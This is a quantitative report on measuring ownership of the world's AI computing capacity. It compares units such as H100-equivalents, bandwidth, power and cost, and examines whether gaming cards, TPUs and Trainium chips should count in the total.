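Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second (TB/s). It multiplies the number of each chip shipped by that chip's bandwidth and adds the results. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has about 40 percent more bandwidth, so Epoch AI has to estimate when customers switched from one to the other. Different assumptions about which versions of each chip sold best give totals from 68 to 75 million TB/s.

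Dividing 70 million TB/s by the reference count gives 3.5 TB/s per H100e, almost the same as the 3.4 TB/s of an H100 itself, so most owners' shares would change little. The H20 is an exception because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with export limits but kept its memory fast. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. According to IFP's figures, the H200 has 4.8 TB/s, 50 percent more than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the 910C has about 3.2 TB/s. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* cites a February 2026 study by the bank MUFG that places the 910C behind the H20 in bandwidth. The H20 must then have more than 3.2 TB/s, or at least 21 TB/s per H100e, six times the world average.

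*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has bought about 1.5 million H20s. These chips amount to 224,000 H100e, or 1.1 percent of the reference count, but they provide at least 6.8 percent of the world's memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk cites the H20 as evidence of a shortcoming in H100e, since the chip is arguably more powerful than an H100 for running models.

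The next table extends the calculation to the other Chinese-held chips with available bandwidth figures. It uses ChinaTalk's counts and assumes that the A800 and H800, Nvidia's earlier versions of the A100 and H100 for China, have the same memory bandwidth as the originals.

| Chips held in China | Number (million) | Million H100e | TB/s per chip | Million TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.50 | 0.22 | at least 3.2 | 4.8 |
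| Ascend 910C | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| A100 and A800 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| H800 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.58 | 0.94 | | 7.9 |
| Share of world total | | 4.7% | | 11% |

China's share more than doubles even though the chips are the same, and its main supplier changes from Huawei to Nvidia. In operations, Huawei's two Ascend models provide about 700,000 H100e and Nvidia's chips about 440,000. In bandwidth, Nvidia's chips provide at least 5.8 million TB/s, while Huawei's would provide only 4 million even if its 600,000 older 910B chips were as fast as the 910C.

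Neither measure fully describes China's capacity. The bandwidth share suggests how many people Chinese companies could serve, but it overstates their capacity to train large models, because 1.5 million H20s can do only as much arithmetic as 224,000 H100s.

### Electrical power

Companies often disclose the power of their data centers rather than the number of chips inside, and outsiders can check the size of a site against satellite images. Power also limits how many chips an owner can run. It is an imperfect unit because newer chips do more work per watt.

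Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts for each H100, including its share of the other computing equipment, and 2,090 watts for each B200. One megawatt therefore supports 688 H100e if the chips are H100s, or about 1,210 H100e if they are B200s. If an actor had 40 percent of the world's H100e, all in H100s, and everyone else had only B200s, that actor would account for 54 percent of the power, and so would have a majority in megawatts but not in operations.

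Trainium2 uses about 871 watts per chip and provides 754 H100e per megawatt. For the other chips Anthropic rents, Epoch assumes 977 H100e per megawatt, the midpoint between its figures for Nvidia's chips (945) and Google's TPUs (1,009). Trainium2 therefore needs about 30 percent more power than those chips for the same number of operations. If the rest of the reference count also provided 977 H100e per megawatt, the world total would be about 20.7 gigawatts, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips would account for 5.9 percent of the total measured in power, compared with 4.6 percent measured in H100e. Google's share would fall from 25 to about 24 percent.

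The same difference affects estimates of Anthropic's compute, which Epoch calculates from a reported 1.4 gigawatts. If Trainium2 chips used 20 percent of that power, Anthropic would have 1.3 million H100e. If they used 80 percent, it would have 1.11 million.

Published power figures are easy to misuse because they cover different equipment. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, about half of the 1,453 watts that Epoch allows for the chip and the equipment around it, and cooling adds more. Epoch's total for the chips alone is over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, or about 13 gigawatts when scaled up to the reference count. OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts most likely covers all its computing equipment. Dividing it by the comparable 20.7 gigawatts gives OpenAI 9 percent of the world's compute, while dividing it by the 13 gigawatts for the chips alone would give about 14 percent.

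### Purchase cost

Spending measures how much of the economy's effort goes into AI compute, and buyers consider memory and reliability when they value a chip. But the price also includes the seller's profit, which companies that design their own chips largely avoid. Trainium2 costs Amazon roughly $4,000, according to an analyst estimate that Epoch AI cites. An H100 has 1.5 times the arithmetic speed and costs more than $20,000. Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, or $5,200 per H100e, while a B300 costs roughly $43,000, or $17,000 per H100e.

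Google's share is therefore much smaller in dollars. By Epoch's estimates, Google spent about $19 billion on TPUs in 2024 and 2025 and about $18 billion on Nvidia's chips, or 8 to 9 percent of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia sold $213 billion of AI computing equipment from February 2024 to October 2025. With the TPUs, about $10 billion of AMD's chips and $6 billion of Trainium2, the total is roughly $248 billion. Google's $37 billion is 15 percent of that, compared with 25 percent of the operations. The periods don't match exactly, but adding Huawei's sales and Nvidia's for the last two months of 2025 would lower Google's share further.

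Prices can also change while chips stay the same. The average price of a Siyuan 590 rose from about 46,600 yuan in 2024 to 58,800 yuan in 2025, so weighting by price would have counted the same chip for 26 percent more a year later. In 2025 an H20 cost about $11,400, or about $76,000 per H100e. The high price per H100e may reflect the value of the H20's memory, but Chinese buyers also had few legal alternatives.

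Adding up chips by production cost would exclude the seller's profit, but the total would mostly measure memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, while the silicon that does the arithmetic made up 13 to 14 percent.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the unit. Anthropic had about 74 percent as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo to investors, and Epoch estimates from the two companies' power figures that it had 68 percent as many H100e. But Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much on cloud computing during 2025. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference. Late growth could explain more, because annual spending understates the year-end capacity of a company that expanded shortly before the year ended.

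### Peak speed and measured performance

All the physical units above are based on chips' specifications, and they rarely reach their peak speed in practice. The H100 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic speed, so each counts as 1 H100e, but Nvidia reports that the H200 can run language models up to twice as fast because its memory is larger and faster.

The links between chips also matter, because a large model has to be spread across many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries with the same total operations per second. One has four times as many chips, but most are old or weak, and slow memory and connections prevent it from training the next generation of frontier models. An H100e total would rank the two countries as equals.

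Benchmarks of Blackwell chips show how much a measured ratio can depend on the test. Nvidia advertises that a B200 in its largest server system runs models 30 times as fast as an H200, although its 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. IFP attributes much of the difference to two test conditions. Nvidia ran the Blackwells in 4 bits and the H200s in 8, which doubled the ratio. It also chose a large model that had to respond quickly, which raised the ratio by another factor of 3.5 because this task suits the Blackwells' 72-chip networks but not the H200s' 8-chip networks. Without these two conditions the ratio is about 4.3, which Nvidia also measured when it ran B200s in 8 bits without the large network.

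Even the measured ratio of 4.3 is nearly twice the 2.3 implied by IFP's specifications for a standalone B200. IFP estimates that Hoppers provided 35 percent of the combined 8-bit capacity of Hoppers and Blackwells at the end of 2025. If every Blackwell outperformed Hoppers by a factor of 4.3, the Hoppers' share would be 22 percent. That is an upper estimate of the change, because the benchmark covers one kind of work and comes from the company selling the newer chip.

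Using measured performance instead of specifications can also lower a share. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek who found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. Its specifications imply 77 percent, but Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the chip, so Epoch AI assumes it is double the 16-bit speed. At 60 percent, China's 650,000 chips of this type would count as 390,000 H100e instead of 500,000, and China's share of the reference count would fall from 5.7 to about 5.2 percent.

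Independent tests could eventually replace published specifications. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that runs the same tasks, including long sessions of AI coding agents, on different companies' chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations.

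Owners that stopped buying chips would lose share faster under such an index. A company that began the year with 25 percent of the world total in both units and bought nothing would end it with 9.6 percent of the world's 8-bit operations (25/2.6), but only 5.4 percent of the world's capacity to run agents (25/4.6).

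## Consumer devices and other chips outside data centers

The reference count covers only chips sold for data centers. It leaves out the graphics cards in gaming PCs and workstations, the computers in cars, and the processors in phones and laptops, although all of these can run AI models. Epoch AI excludes them because they bring in much less revenue than data-center chips and are less suitable for large AI workloads. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker, because a dollar spent on a gaming card buys several times as many operations as a dollar spent on an accelerator. If counted at peak speed, the world's gaming cards could push the five hyperscalers below half of the world total.

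### Revenue and operations

Gaming cards and AI accelerators have a common origin. A graphics processor has many parallel units that calculate the colors of millions of pixels at once, and these units also suit neural networks. Nvidia leads both markets. It supplied 92 percent of the graphics cards sold for desktop PCs in the third quarter of 2025, according to Kundu's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share*.

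Close to 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centers, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the other segments are much smaller. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, data centers brought in $193.7 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue, or 89.7 percent. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, they brought in $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, or 93 percent.

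Nvidia's gaming revenue was about $16 billion in the year to January 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion*. That is 7 percent of Nvidia's sales, but the cards' prices imply a much larger share of the computing capacity it sold. Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Unveils New Chips, Desktop PC to Protect AI Lead* gives launch prices of $549 for the RTX 5070 and $1,999 for the RTX 5090, the fastest gaming card of that generation. At dense 8-bit speeds of 247 trillion and 838 trillion operations per second, the two cards equal 0.125 and 0.42 H100e. At launch prices, buyers paid $4,400 to $4,700 per H100e, about a quarter of the $17,000 that buyers of Nvidia's B300 accelerator paid.

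At $4,500 per H100e, $16 billion buys about 3.6 million H100e. The real number is probably higher, because the companies that assemble and sell the cards keep part of the retail price. By Epoch's figures, all makers together sold 10 to 13 million H100e of AI accelerators in 2025. Gaming chips brought in only 7 percent of Nvidia's revenue but added roughly 30 percent as many operations as all the AI accelerators sold that year.

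### How many gaming cards, and how fast

Estimating the total stock requires the number of cards in use and their typical speed. eWeek's *NVIDIA Steps on the AI Gas at CES 2024* reported an installed base of 100 million GeForce RTX chips in January 2024. The RTX gaming line began in 2018, and its chips include units made for AI arithmetic.

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research covers desktop cards from all makers. In *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*, it forecast an installed base of 172 million by 2028. Its other recent forecasts, both for 2029, were 152 million, as Kundu reported, and 183 million, according to Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%*. None of these is a count for the end of 2025, but the firm expects yearly shipments to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028, according to eTeknix's *Graphics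 Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly*, so the installed base is unlikely to grow much between 2025 and 2028. A base of 172 million is also a little under four years of sales at the 2025 rate, which is a reasonable working life for a gaming card.

Including laptops raises the chip count by about half. Nvidia shipped about 11.25 million graphics chips for desktops and 6.1 million for notebooks and compact PCs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Applying that ratio to 172 million desktop cards gives a total of 265 million chips.

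Speed is harder to estimate because no single card is typical. In the November 2025 survey of users of Steam, the largest online store for PC games, the most common card was the RTX 3060, which accounted for only 4.33 percent. It can do about 102 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.052 H100e. The most common card of the newest generation, the RTX 5070, accounted for 2.23 percent and is more than twice as fast.

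Using advertised speeds would badly inflate the estimate. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) and the RTX 5080 at 1,801. These figures are for 4-bit operations and assume sparsity (skipping zeros), which doubles the speed. Halving them once to convert to 8-bit operations and again to remove sparsity gives 838 and 450 trillion. Without that correction, the RTX 5090, a $1,999 gaming card, would count as 1.7 H100s. The correction depends on the chip generation, since Nvidia's figure for the older RTX 4090 is already for 8-bit operations and needs halving only once.

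The next table applies the adding rule to four versions of the estimate, assuming that the hyperscalers and Google own none of the cards.

| Cards counted | Speed of each | Million H100e | Hyperscalers' share | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference count) | – | 0 | 71% | 25% |
| 100 million RTX chips | RTX 3060 | 5.2 | 56% | 20% |
| 172 million desktop cards | RTX 3060 | 8.9 | 49% | 17% |
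| 265 million, with laptops | RTX 3060 | 13.7 | 42% | 15% |
| 265 million, with laptops | RTX 5070 | 33 | 27% | 9% |

The hyperscalers lose their majority if consumer chips owned by others total more than 8.4 million H100e. That equals 163 million cards as fast as an RTX 3060 or 67 million as fast as an RTX 5070. Only the low case falls below this threshold, and its chip count dates from two years before the reference count. If every card is as fast as an RTX 3060, Jon Peddie Research's three forecasts for desktop cards alone come to 7.8, 8.9 and 9.4 million H100e, so the hyperscalers would hold almost exactly half.

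The high case overestimates the cards in use in 2025, since few gamers had a chip as fast as the RTX 5070, but it is still a useful ceiling. Peddie, in *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter*, forecast a base of 2,867 million PC graphics processors of every kind, most built into the main processor, with separate graphics chips in 25 percent of PCs. A quarter of that base would be about 720 million chips. Even if all of them, including many that are a decade old, matched an RTX 3060, they would total only 37 million H100e.

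The true total is probably between the second and third cases, at roughly 9 to 14 million H100e. Older cards without AI units lower the average speed relative to an RTX 3060, while cards like the RTX 4090, which is more than six times as fast as the 3060, raise it.

The choice matters less each year. Desktop card shipments were 6.6 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. With a world total of 32 million H100e in mid-2026, the break-even point for a 71 percent share would be 13.4 million H100e instead of 8.4 million.

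### Workstations, cars and phones

Nvidia's other products outside data centers add less compute than its gaming cards. Nvidia now reports all its revenue outside data centers as "Edge Computing", which covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, mobile-network base stations, robots and cars, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's latest financial report removes Gaming as a segment*. This revenue was $22.2 billion for the year to January 2026, of which about $6 billion came from products other than gaming. At the gaming cards' price per operation, $6 billion would buy 1.4 million H100e. The actual figure should be much lower, because workstation cards cost several times as much as gaming cards built on the same chips.

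Phones and laptops without a separate graphics chip are slow individually, but there are very many of them. Microsoft requires PCs labeled Copilot+ to have a processor capable of at least 40 trillion AI operations per second. That is 0.02 H100e, but a billion phones and laptops that met the standard would total 20 million H100e, as much as the reference count.

Epoch AI argues, partly by comparing revenue, that consumer devices do not matter much collectively. Nvidia's data-center business alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, out of roughly $800 billion for all semiconductors, and dedicated AI chips are far better suited to AI than ordinary processors. The comparison is more persuasive for ordinary processors than for graphics cards, because ordinary processors do few parallel operations per dollar. It is weak evidence about the small AI units that phone makers now put next to those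 processors.

A total that includes every device able to do 8-bit arithmetic therefore has no natural limit. Nobody could hold a majority of it, and it would measure phone ownership as much as capacity to develop AI.

### What scattered chips can do

The better reason for leaving these devices out is that their computing power is hard to combine. The first obstacle is memory, because a chip needs fast access to a model's weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 on an RTX 5090 and 12 on an RTX 3060 or 5070. An Epoch AI analysis reproduced by Longterm Wiki found that an RTX 5090 can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters (weights). At the same ratio, a 12-gigabyte card could hold about 15 billion.

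That is enough to make a gaming PC useful. The same analysis found that a single top gaming card could run models equal to the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. Compared with data center chips, gaming cards also do better in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. An RTX 3060 reads 0.36 terabytes per second (TB/s), about a tenth of an H100's rate, but has only a twentieth of its arithmetic speed. At that rate, the 172 million desktop cards would together read 62 million TB/s, nearly as much as the 70 million TB/s that Epoch estimates for all AI chips. This category is therefore a bigger concern if capacity for running models is measured in bandwidth rather than operations.

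Running a model that fits on one card needs no connection between cards, so people who use AI on their own PCs replace some demand for data centers. Training a model, or serving one too large for a single card, does need a connection. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples, and then all the chips combine their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, each set of corrections is 20 gigabytes. An H100 can send that to a neighboring chip in about 0.04 seconds over Nvidia's own links. A home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would take almost 27 minutes, and training needs many thousands of steps.

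Researchers have greatly reduced this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and occasionally merges it with the others. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, at sites on three continents. By also compressing the corrections, it cut communication about 400-fold. At that rate, the 27 minutes per step would average out to 4 seconds. But each site was a server with eight H100s, and never more than 14 servers ran at once. The experiment shows that distance between data centers is becoming less of an obstacle, but not that gaming cards in people's homes can replace a data center.

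Prime Intellect divided the work differently for its May 2025 model, INTELLECT-2. It started with an existing 32-billion-parameter model and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Volunteers' machines generated the attempts, and a central cluster updated the model. This suits scattered computers because each attempt is independent and the answers take little data to send. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, scattered machines could become more useful to them.

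Size is the remaining problem. Covenant-72B, a model from 2026, has 72 billion parameters, and participants who could join and leave freely trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes around six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

operations. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Colossus in early 2025, could do that in under two hours at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed. One of the most ambitious internet training runs so far is thus a morning's work for a cluster that was itself a small part of the world total.

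### A discount instead of an exclusion

Consumer chips are neither worthless for AI nor equal to accelerators of the same peak speed, so a careful count could include them at a reduced weight. If C is their peak compute and w the weight given to each unit of it, an actor that owns none of them has the share

s' = s / (1 + wC/T)

The hyperscalers lose their majority when the weight w exceeds 8.4 million divided by C. That threshold is 61 percent if C is 13.7 million H100e, and still 25 percent in the high case of 33 million.

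A weight that high is hard to justify. If a gaming PC is switched on and free for six hours a day, and half of all owners would lend or rent out their cards, the weight falls to 12.5 percent, before accounting for small memory or slow links. For training a frontier model, the weight today is close to zero. Ten percent is therefore generous for most purposes, and at that weight the hyperscalers' share would be 69 percent in the low case and 61 percent in the high case.

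A narrower majority is less safe. An actor with 52 percent of the reference count would fall to 48.7 percent if the count also included 13.7 million H100e of consumer chips at a weight of 10 percent. Anyone who announces that a company has just crossed the majority threshold should check that the result still holds with a small allowance for consumer chips.

The weight given to consumer chips also depends on who owns them, but how ownership matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent one actor from overpowering the rest of the world, the denominator should measure the compute that others could use against that actor. Millions of gamers with no common organization could use very little of theirs this way, so counting their cards in full would make a dominant company look less dominant than it is. If the purpose is to protect people's access to AI, cards at home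 matter more, because no company can switch them off.

Some scattered devices have a common controller. For example, a carmaker that updates its vehicles over the internet can decide what their computers run even after selling the cars. Tesla's 2019 car computer can do 144 trillion operations per second, so five million cars with that computer would have 0.36 million H100e, or 1.8 percent of the reference count. A count based on control could reasonably assign some of that to the carmaker, though the cars would need power and a data connection to do any work for it.

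### The legal line between gaming and data-center chips

American export law already separates consumer chips from data-center chips. Category 3A090 of the Commerce Department's control list defines the AI chips that need permission for export to China and some other countries. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bits per operation. Under the October 2023 version, the strictest controls apply to chips that have either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by silicon area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. A second tier covers some slower or less dense chips.

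A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers, such as a gaming card, falls outside the category if its TPP is below 4,800 (0.30 H100e).

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | H100e | Inside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | gaming | 3,600 | 0.23 | no |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D | gaming, in China | 4,700 | 0.30 | no |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | gaming | 5,300 | 0.33 | yes |
| Nvidia L40 | data centers | 5,800 | 0.37 | yes |
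| Nvidia RTX 5090 | gaming | 6,700 | 0.42 | yes |

The exemption keeps the RTX 5080 outside the rule. Its performance density is about 9.5, so the rule would cover the same chip if Nvidia sold it for servers. After the 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers to stay under the limit of 4,800 for total processing performance. For gaming cards above that limit, sellers can notify the government before exporting, which is easier than getting a full license.

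The line between data center and consumer chips is a poor guide to what a chip can do for AI. The L40, a data center chip, and the RTX 4090, a gaming chip, use the same silicon design, and the RTX 4090 is about nine-tenths as fast. Epoch AI's count excludes the RTX 4090. It includes the L40 in its scope, but Epoch has so little information about L40 sales that it sets them to zero, which in effect counts spending on L40s as spending on H100s.

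Counting every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however it is marketed, would add the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. The Steam survey gives a rough ceiling on their numbers. The RTX 4090's share must have been below the leading card's 4.33 percent, and the RTX 5090's below the RTX 5070's 2.23 percent. Applied to 172 million desktop cards, those percentages give at most about 7.4 million RTX 4090s and 3.8 million RTX 5090s, or 4.1 million H100e together. The hyperscalers' share would still be at least 59 percent.

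The case for counting consumer cards is strongest for those that people have moved into servers. In late 2023, after the new rule, Chinese workshops were rebuilding RTX 4090s as cards for AI servers. A million of these would add 0.33 million H100e to the world total and raise China's share from 5.7 to about 7.2 percent. They would need no discount for home internet connections or owners' gaming, although each would still have less memory than an H100.

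## Custom accelerators such as TPUs and Trainium

Custom accelerators make up about a quarter of the reference count. Google's TPUs total almost 4 million H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 chips about 0.9 million. Unlike gaming cards, these chips run in large clusters and are used for frontier AI work. Google DeepMind trains and runs its models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both kinds. Some counts exclude these chips because no outside customer buys them. In those counts, Google is no longer the largest owner of AI compute and has about 7 percent of the total.

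### Why sales figures miss them

Nvidia's chip sales appear in its revenue, so a total based on chipmakers' sales includes them. Google kept all the TPUs it received through 2025, and Epoch AI knows of no Trainium chips that Amazon has sold. Both companies rent the chips to cloud customers. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, and Amazon first gave a number for Trainium2 in February 2026. According to a speaker at an OECD competition meeting, hyperscalers design such chips to depend less on Nvidia and to get hardware better suited to machine learning.

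Many well-known figures for Nvidia's dominance omit these chips. The Star's *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (2024) gives Nvidia 84 percent of the market for graphics processors, or GPUs, with Intel and AMD as its rivals. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites estimates of more than 90 percent of data-center GPUs in 2026. TPUs and Trainium chips are not GPUs, so neither market includes them. Epoch AI counts them and puts Nvidia at just over 60 percent of all AI compute. If Nvidia had 60 percent of the reference count, removing TPUs and Trainium2 would raise its share to about 80 percent:

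0.60 / (1 − 0.246) ≈ 0.80

Most of the gap between these figures may therefore come from the choice of chips rather than a disagreement about Nvidia's sales.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Google designs the TPU's overall architecture. Broadcom completes the design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom does not disclose how much Google pays, but Epoch AI can estimate it from Broadcom's other disclosures.

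Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70 percent of this revenue and networking chips make up the rest. That puts accelerator revenue at $8 to 8.5 billion, nearly all of it from Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting this leaves $7 to 7.5 billion from Google.

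Broadcom's AI chip revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion, of which roughly $13 billion came from accelerators. By one estimate that Epoch uses, Google accounted for about 90 percent of the accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion. Google's total capital spending grew by about 75 percent from 2024 to 2025, and if TPU spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached a similar $12 to 13 billion.

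The next step is the price per chip. Epoch adds up what each TPU costs to make, including the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit. If m is Broadcom's gross margin, the fraction of the price left after production costs, then

price = cost / (1 − m)

Epoch's central estimate for the margin m is 60 percent, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Its plausible range is 50 to 65 percent, and Google gets 30 percent fewer chips for the same money at the top of that range than at the bottom. One analyst has put the margin at 55 percent, while Tan rejected a suggestion that it was as low as 45 to 50 percent.

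The table shows the four generations that supply nearly all TPU compute. The prices are medians, and the quantities are Epoch's estimates for October 2022 to early November 2025.

| TPU | Price to Google | H100e per chip | Price per H100e | Million chips | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 | 2.36 | 0.47 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | $12,900 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 | 2.26 | 2.10 |
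| v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

With 0.04 million from older TPUs, the total is 3.1 million H100e. That includes only about 0.3 million for the last quarter of 2025, because Epoch's data ended a month into the quarter. Replacing that with the 976,000 in Voronoi's chart for the whole quarter raises the total to about 3.8 million, in line with Epoch's "almost 4 million".

The v6e provides two-thirds of this compute. Google bought slightly more v5e chips, but they provide less than a quarter as much compute, so an error in how Epoch divides the money among generations could matter. Epoch bases this division on conversations with experts, who said that TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next. If $1 billion that Epoch assigns to the v5e actually went to the v6e, Google would have about 0.15 million more H100e, or less than 1 percent of the reference count.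 The price of the v7 is also uncertain, with outside estimates from $8,000 to $13,000, but few v7s had shipped by the end of 2025.

Tracking TPUs by number is also misleading because they are improving rapidly. Google received about 2.2 million chips in 2024 and 2.35 million in the first ten months of 2025, but the total compute of each period's chips rose from 0.73 million to 2.17 million H100e.

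### Trainium2 and the correction from 2.5 to 1.4 million

Other companies' accounts contain less evidence about Amazon's chips than about Google's. Amazon owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, so it does much of the work that Google pays Broadcom for, and its outside design partners earn much less from each chip.

Epoch AI therefore started from data centers. Amazon built two large sites for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, as part of a program called Project Rainier. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch estimated that they had about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips running at the end of 2025. It assumed that these sites had 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing by the midpoints of both ranges gives

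1.03 / (0.775 × 0.75) ≈ 1.8 million

Epoch's own simulation of this chain gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Its first published estimate, from January 2026, was 2.5 million. In a note in that month's data, Epoch wrote that it was "relatively confident" that shipments had exceeded 2 million.

On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch adopted that figure. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure is for early February rather than the end of December. Epoch suggests the figure could be off by perhaps 10 percent either way, which is less than 0.5 percent of the reference count.

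The original estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the corrected figure. Using it would have raised the hyperscalers' joint share of the world total only from 71 to 72 percent, but it would have raised Trainium2's own share from 4.6 to almost 8 percent, a serious error for anyone estimating Amazon's compute.

The numbers of other Amazon chips are less certain but affect the total less. Estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips run from 200,000 to about 1 million, and even a million would add only 0.2 million H100e. Epoch leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. An early 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast predicted that TSMC would produce about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. Even if each were as fast as Google's TPU v7, they would add only 0.4 million H100e, or 2 percent.

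### Shares with and without custom chips

The removing rule shows how much these chips matter. Google owns about 5 million H100e, of which about 4 million are TPUs. The five hyperscalers own 14.2 million, including all the TPUs and Trainium2 chips. The calculation for Google without either chip is

(5 − 4) / (20 − 4 − 0.92) ≈ 0.07

and for the hyperscalers it is

(14.2 − 4 − 0.92) / (20 − 4 − 0.92) ≈ 0.62

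| Chips in the total | World, million H100e | Google | Meta | Five hyperscalers | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 25% | 11.5% | 71% | 5.7% |
| All but Trainium2 | 19.1 | 26% | 12% | 70% | 6.0% |
| All but TPUs | 16 | 6% | 14% | 64% | 7.2% |
| Neither | 15.1 | 7% | 15% | 62% | 7.6% |

The hyperscalers keep their joint majority in every row because they own about 60 percent of the compute from Nvidia chips. Google has more than twice as much compute as Meta in the full count, but less than half as much when custom chips are excluded. Google's 7 percent share is approximate because it depends on the small difference between two rounded numbers. If Google had 1.2 million H100e of other chips instead of 1 million, its share would be 8 percent.

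Leaving custom chips out of the total could also give false alarms. A company with 7.5 million H100e, all merchant chips, would hold half of the smaller total but only 38 percent of the reference count. The smaller total could also miss a real majority. If Google had 14 million H100e of TPUs and 1 million of merchant chips, it would own half of a world total of 30 million, but only 7 percent of the total without custom chips.

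Epoch AI's confidence interval for TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. At the lower end, Google has 4.1 million of a world total of 19.1 million H100e, or 21 percent. At the upper end, it has 5.5 million of 20.5 million, or 27 percent. The hyperscalers' share stays between 70 and 72 percent.

The Trainium2 correction is a reason to consider errors outside the interval. If Epoch had overestimated TPUs by the same factor of 1.8, Google would have about 18 percent of the world total. An error that large seems less likely for TPUs, because Epoch estimates them from Broadcom's reported revenue instead of guessing what share of a fleet two sites represent. To hold half of the world's compute, Google would need 14 million H100e of TPUs, more than three times the upper end of the interval.

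### MTIA, Maia and Ascend

The reference count leaves out Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. Meta's payments to Broadcom give a rough idea of how large MTIA could be. If all of the $987 million that Meta spent in 2024 had gone to chips at the same price per operation as Google's v6e, it would have bought about 0.22 million H100e, raising Meta's share from 11.5 to 12.5 percent. The real figure for that year is probably lower, because most MTIA chips in use are probably weak early models. Epoch AI considers both programs relatively minor, and both companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

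Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to classify. Huawei designs them but also sells them to other Chinese companies, so they are closer to merchant chips than TPUs are. Comparisons of Nvidia with AMD and Intel omit them. Very few have left China. Most customers elsewhere can buy better American chips, and the US government has warned that using Ascends may bring criminal penalties. Epoch AI credits Ascends to Chinese companies as a group, so its count can't be used to tell whether any one company has a large share of them. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every Ascend it made.

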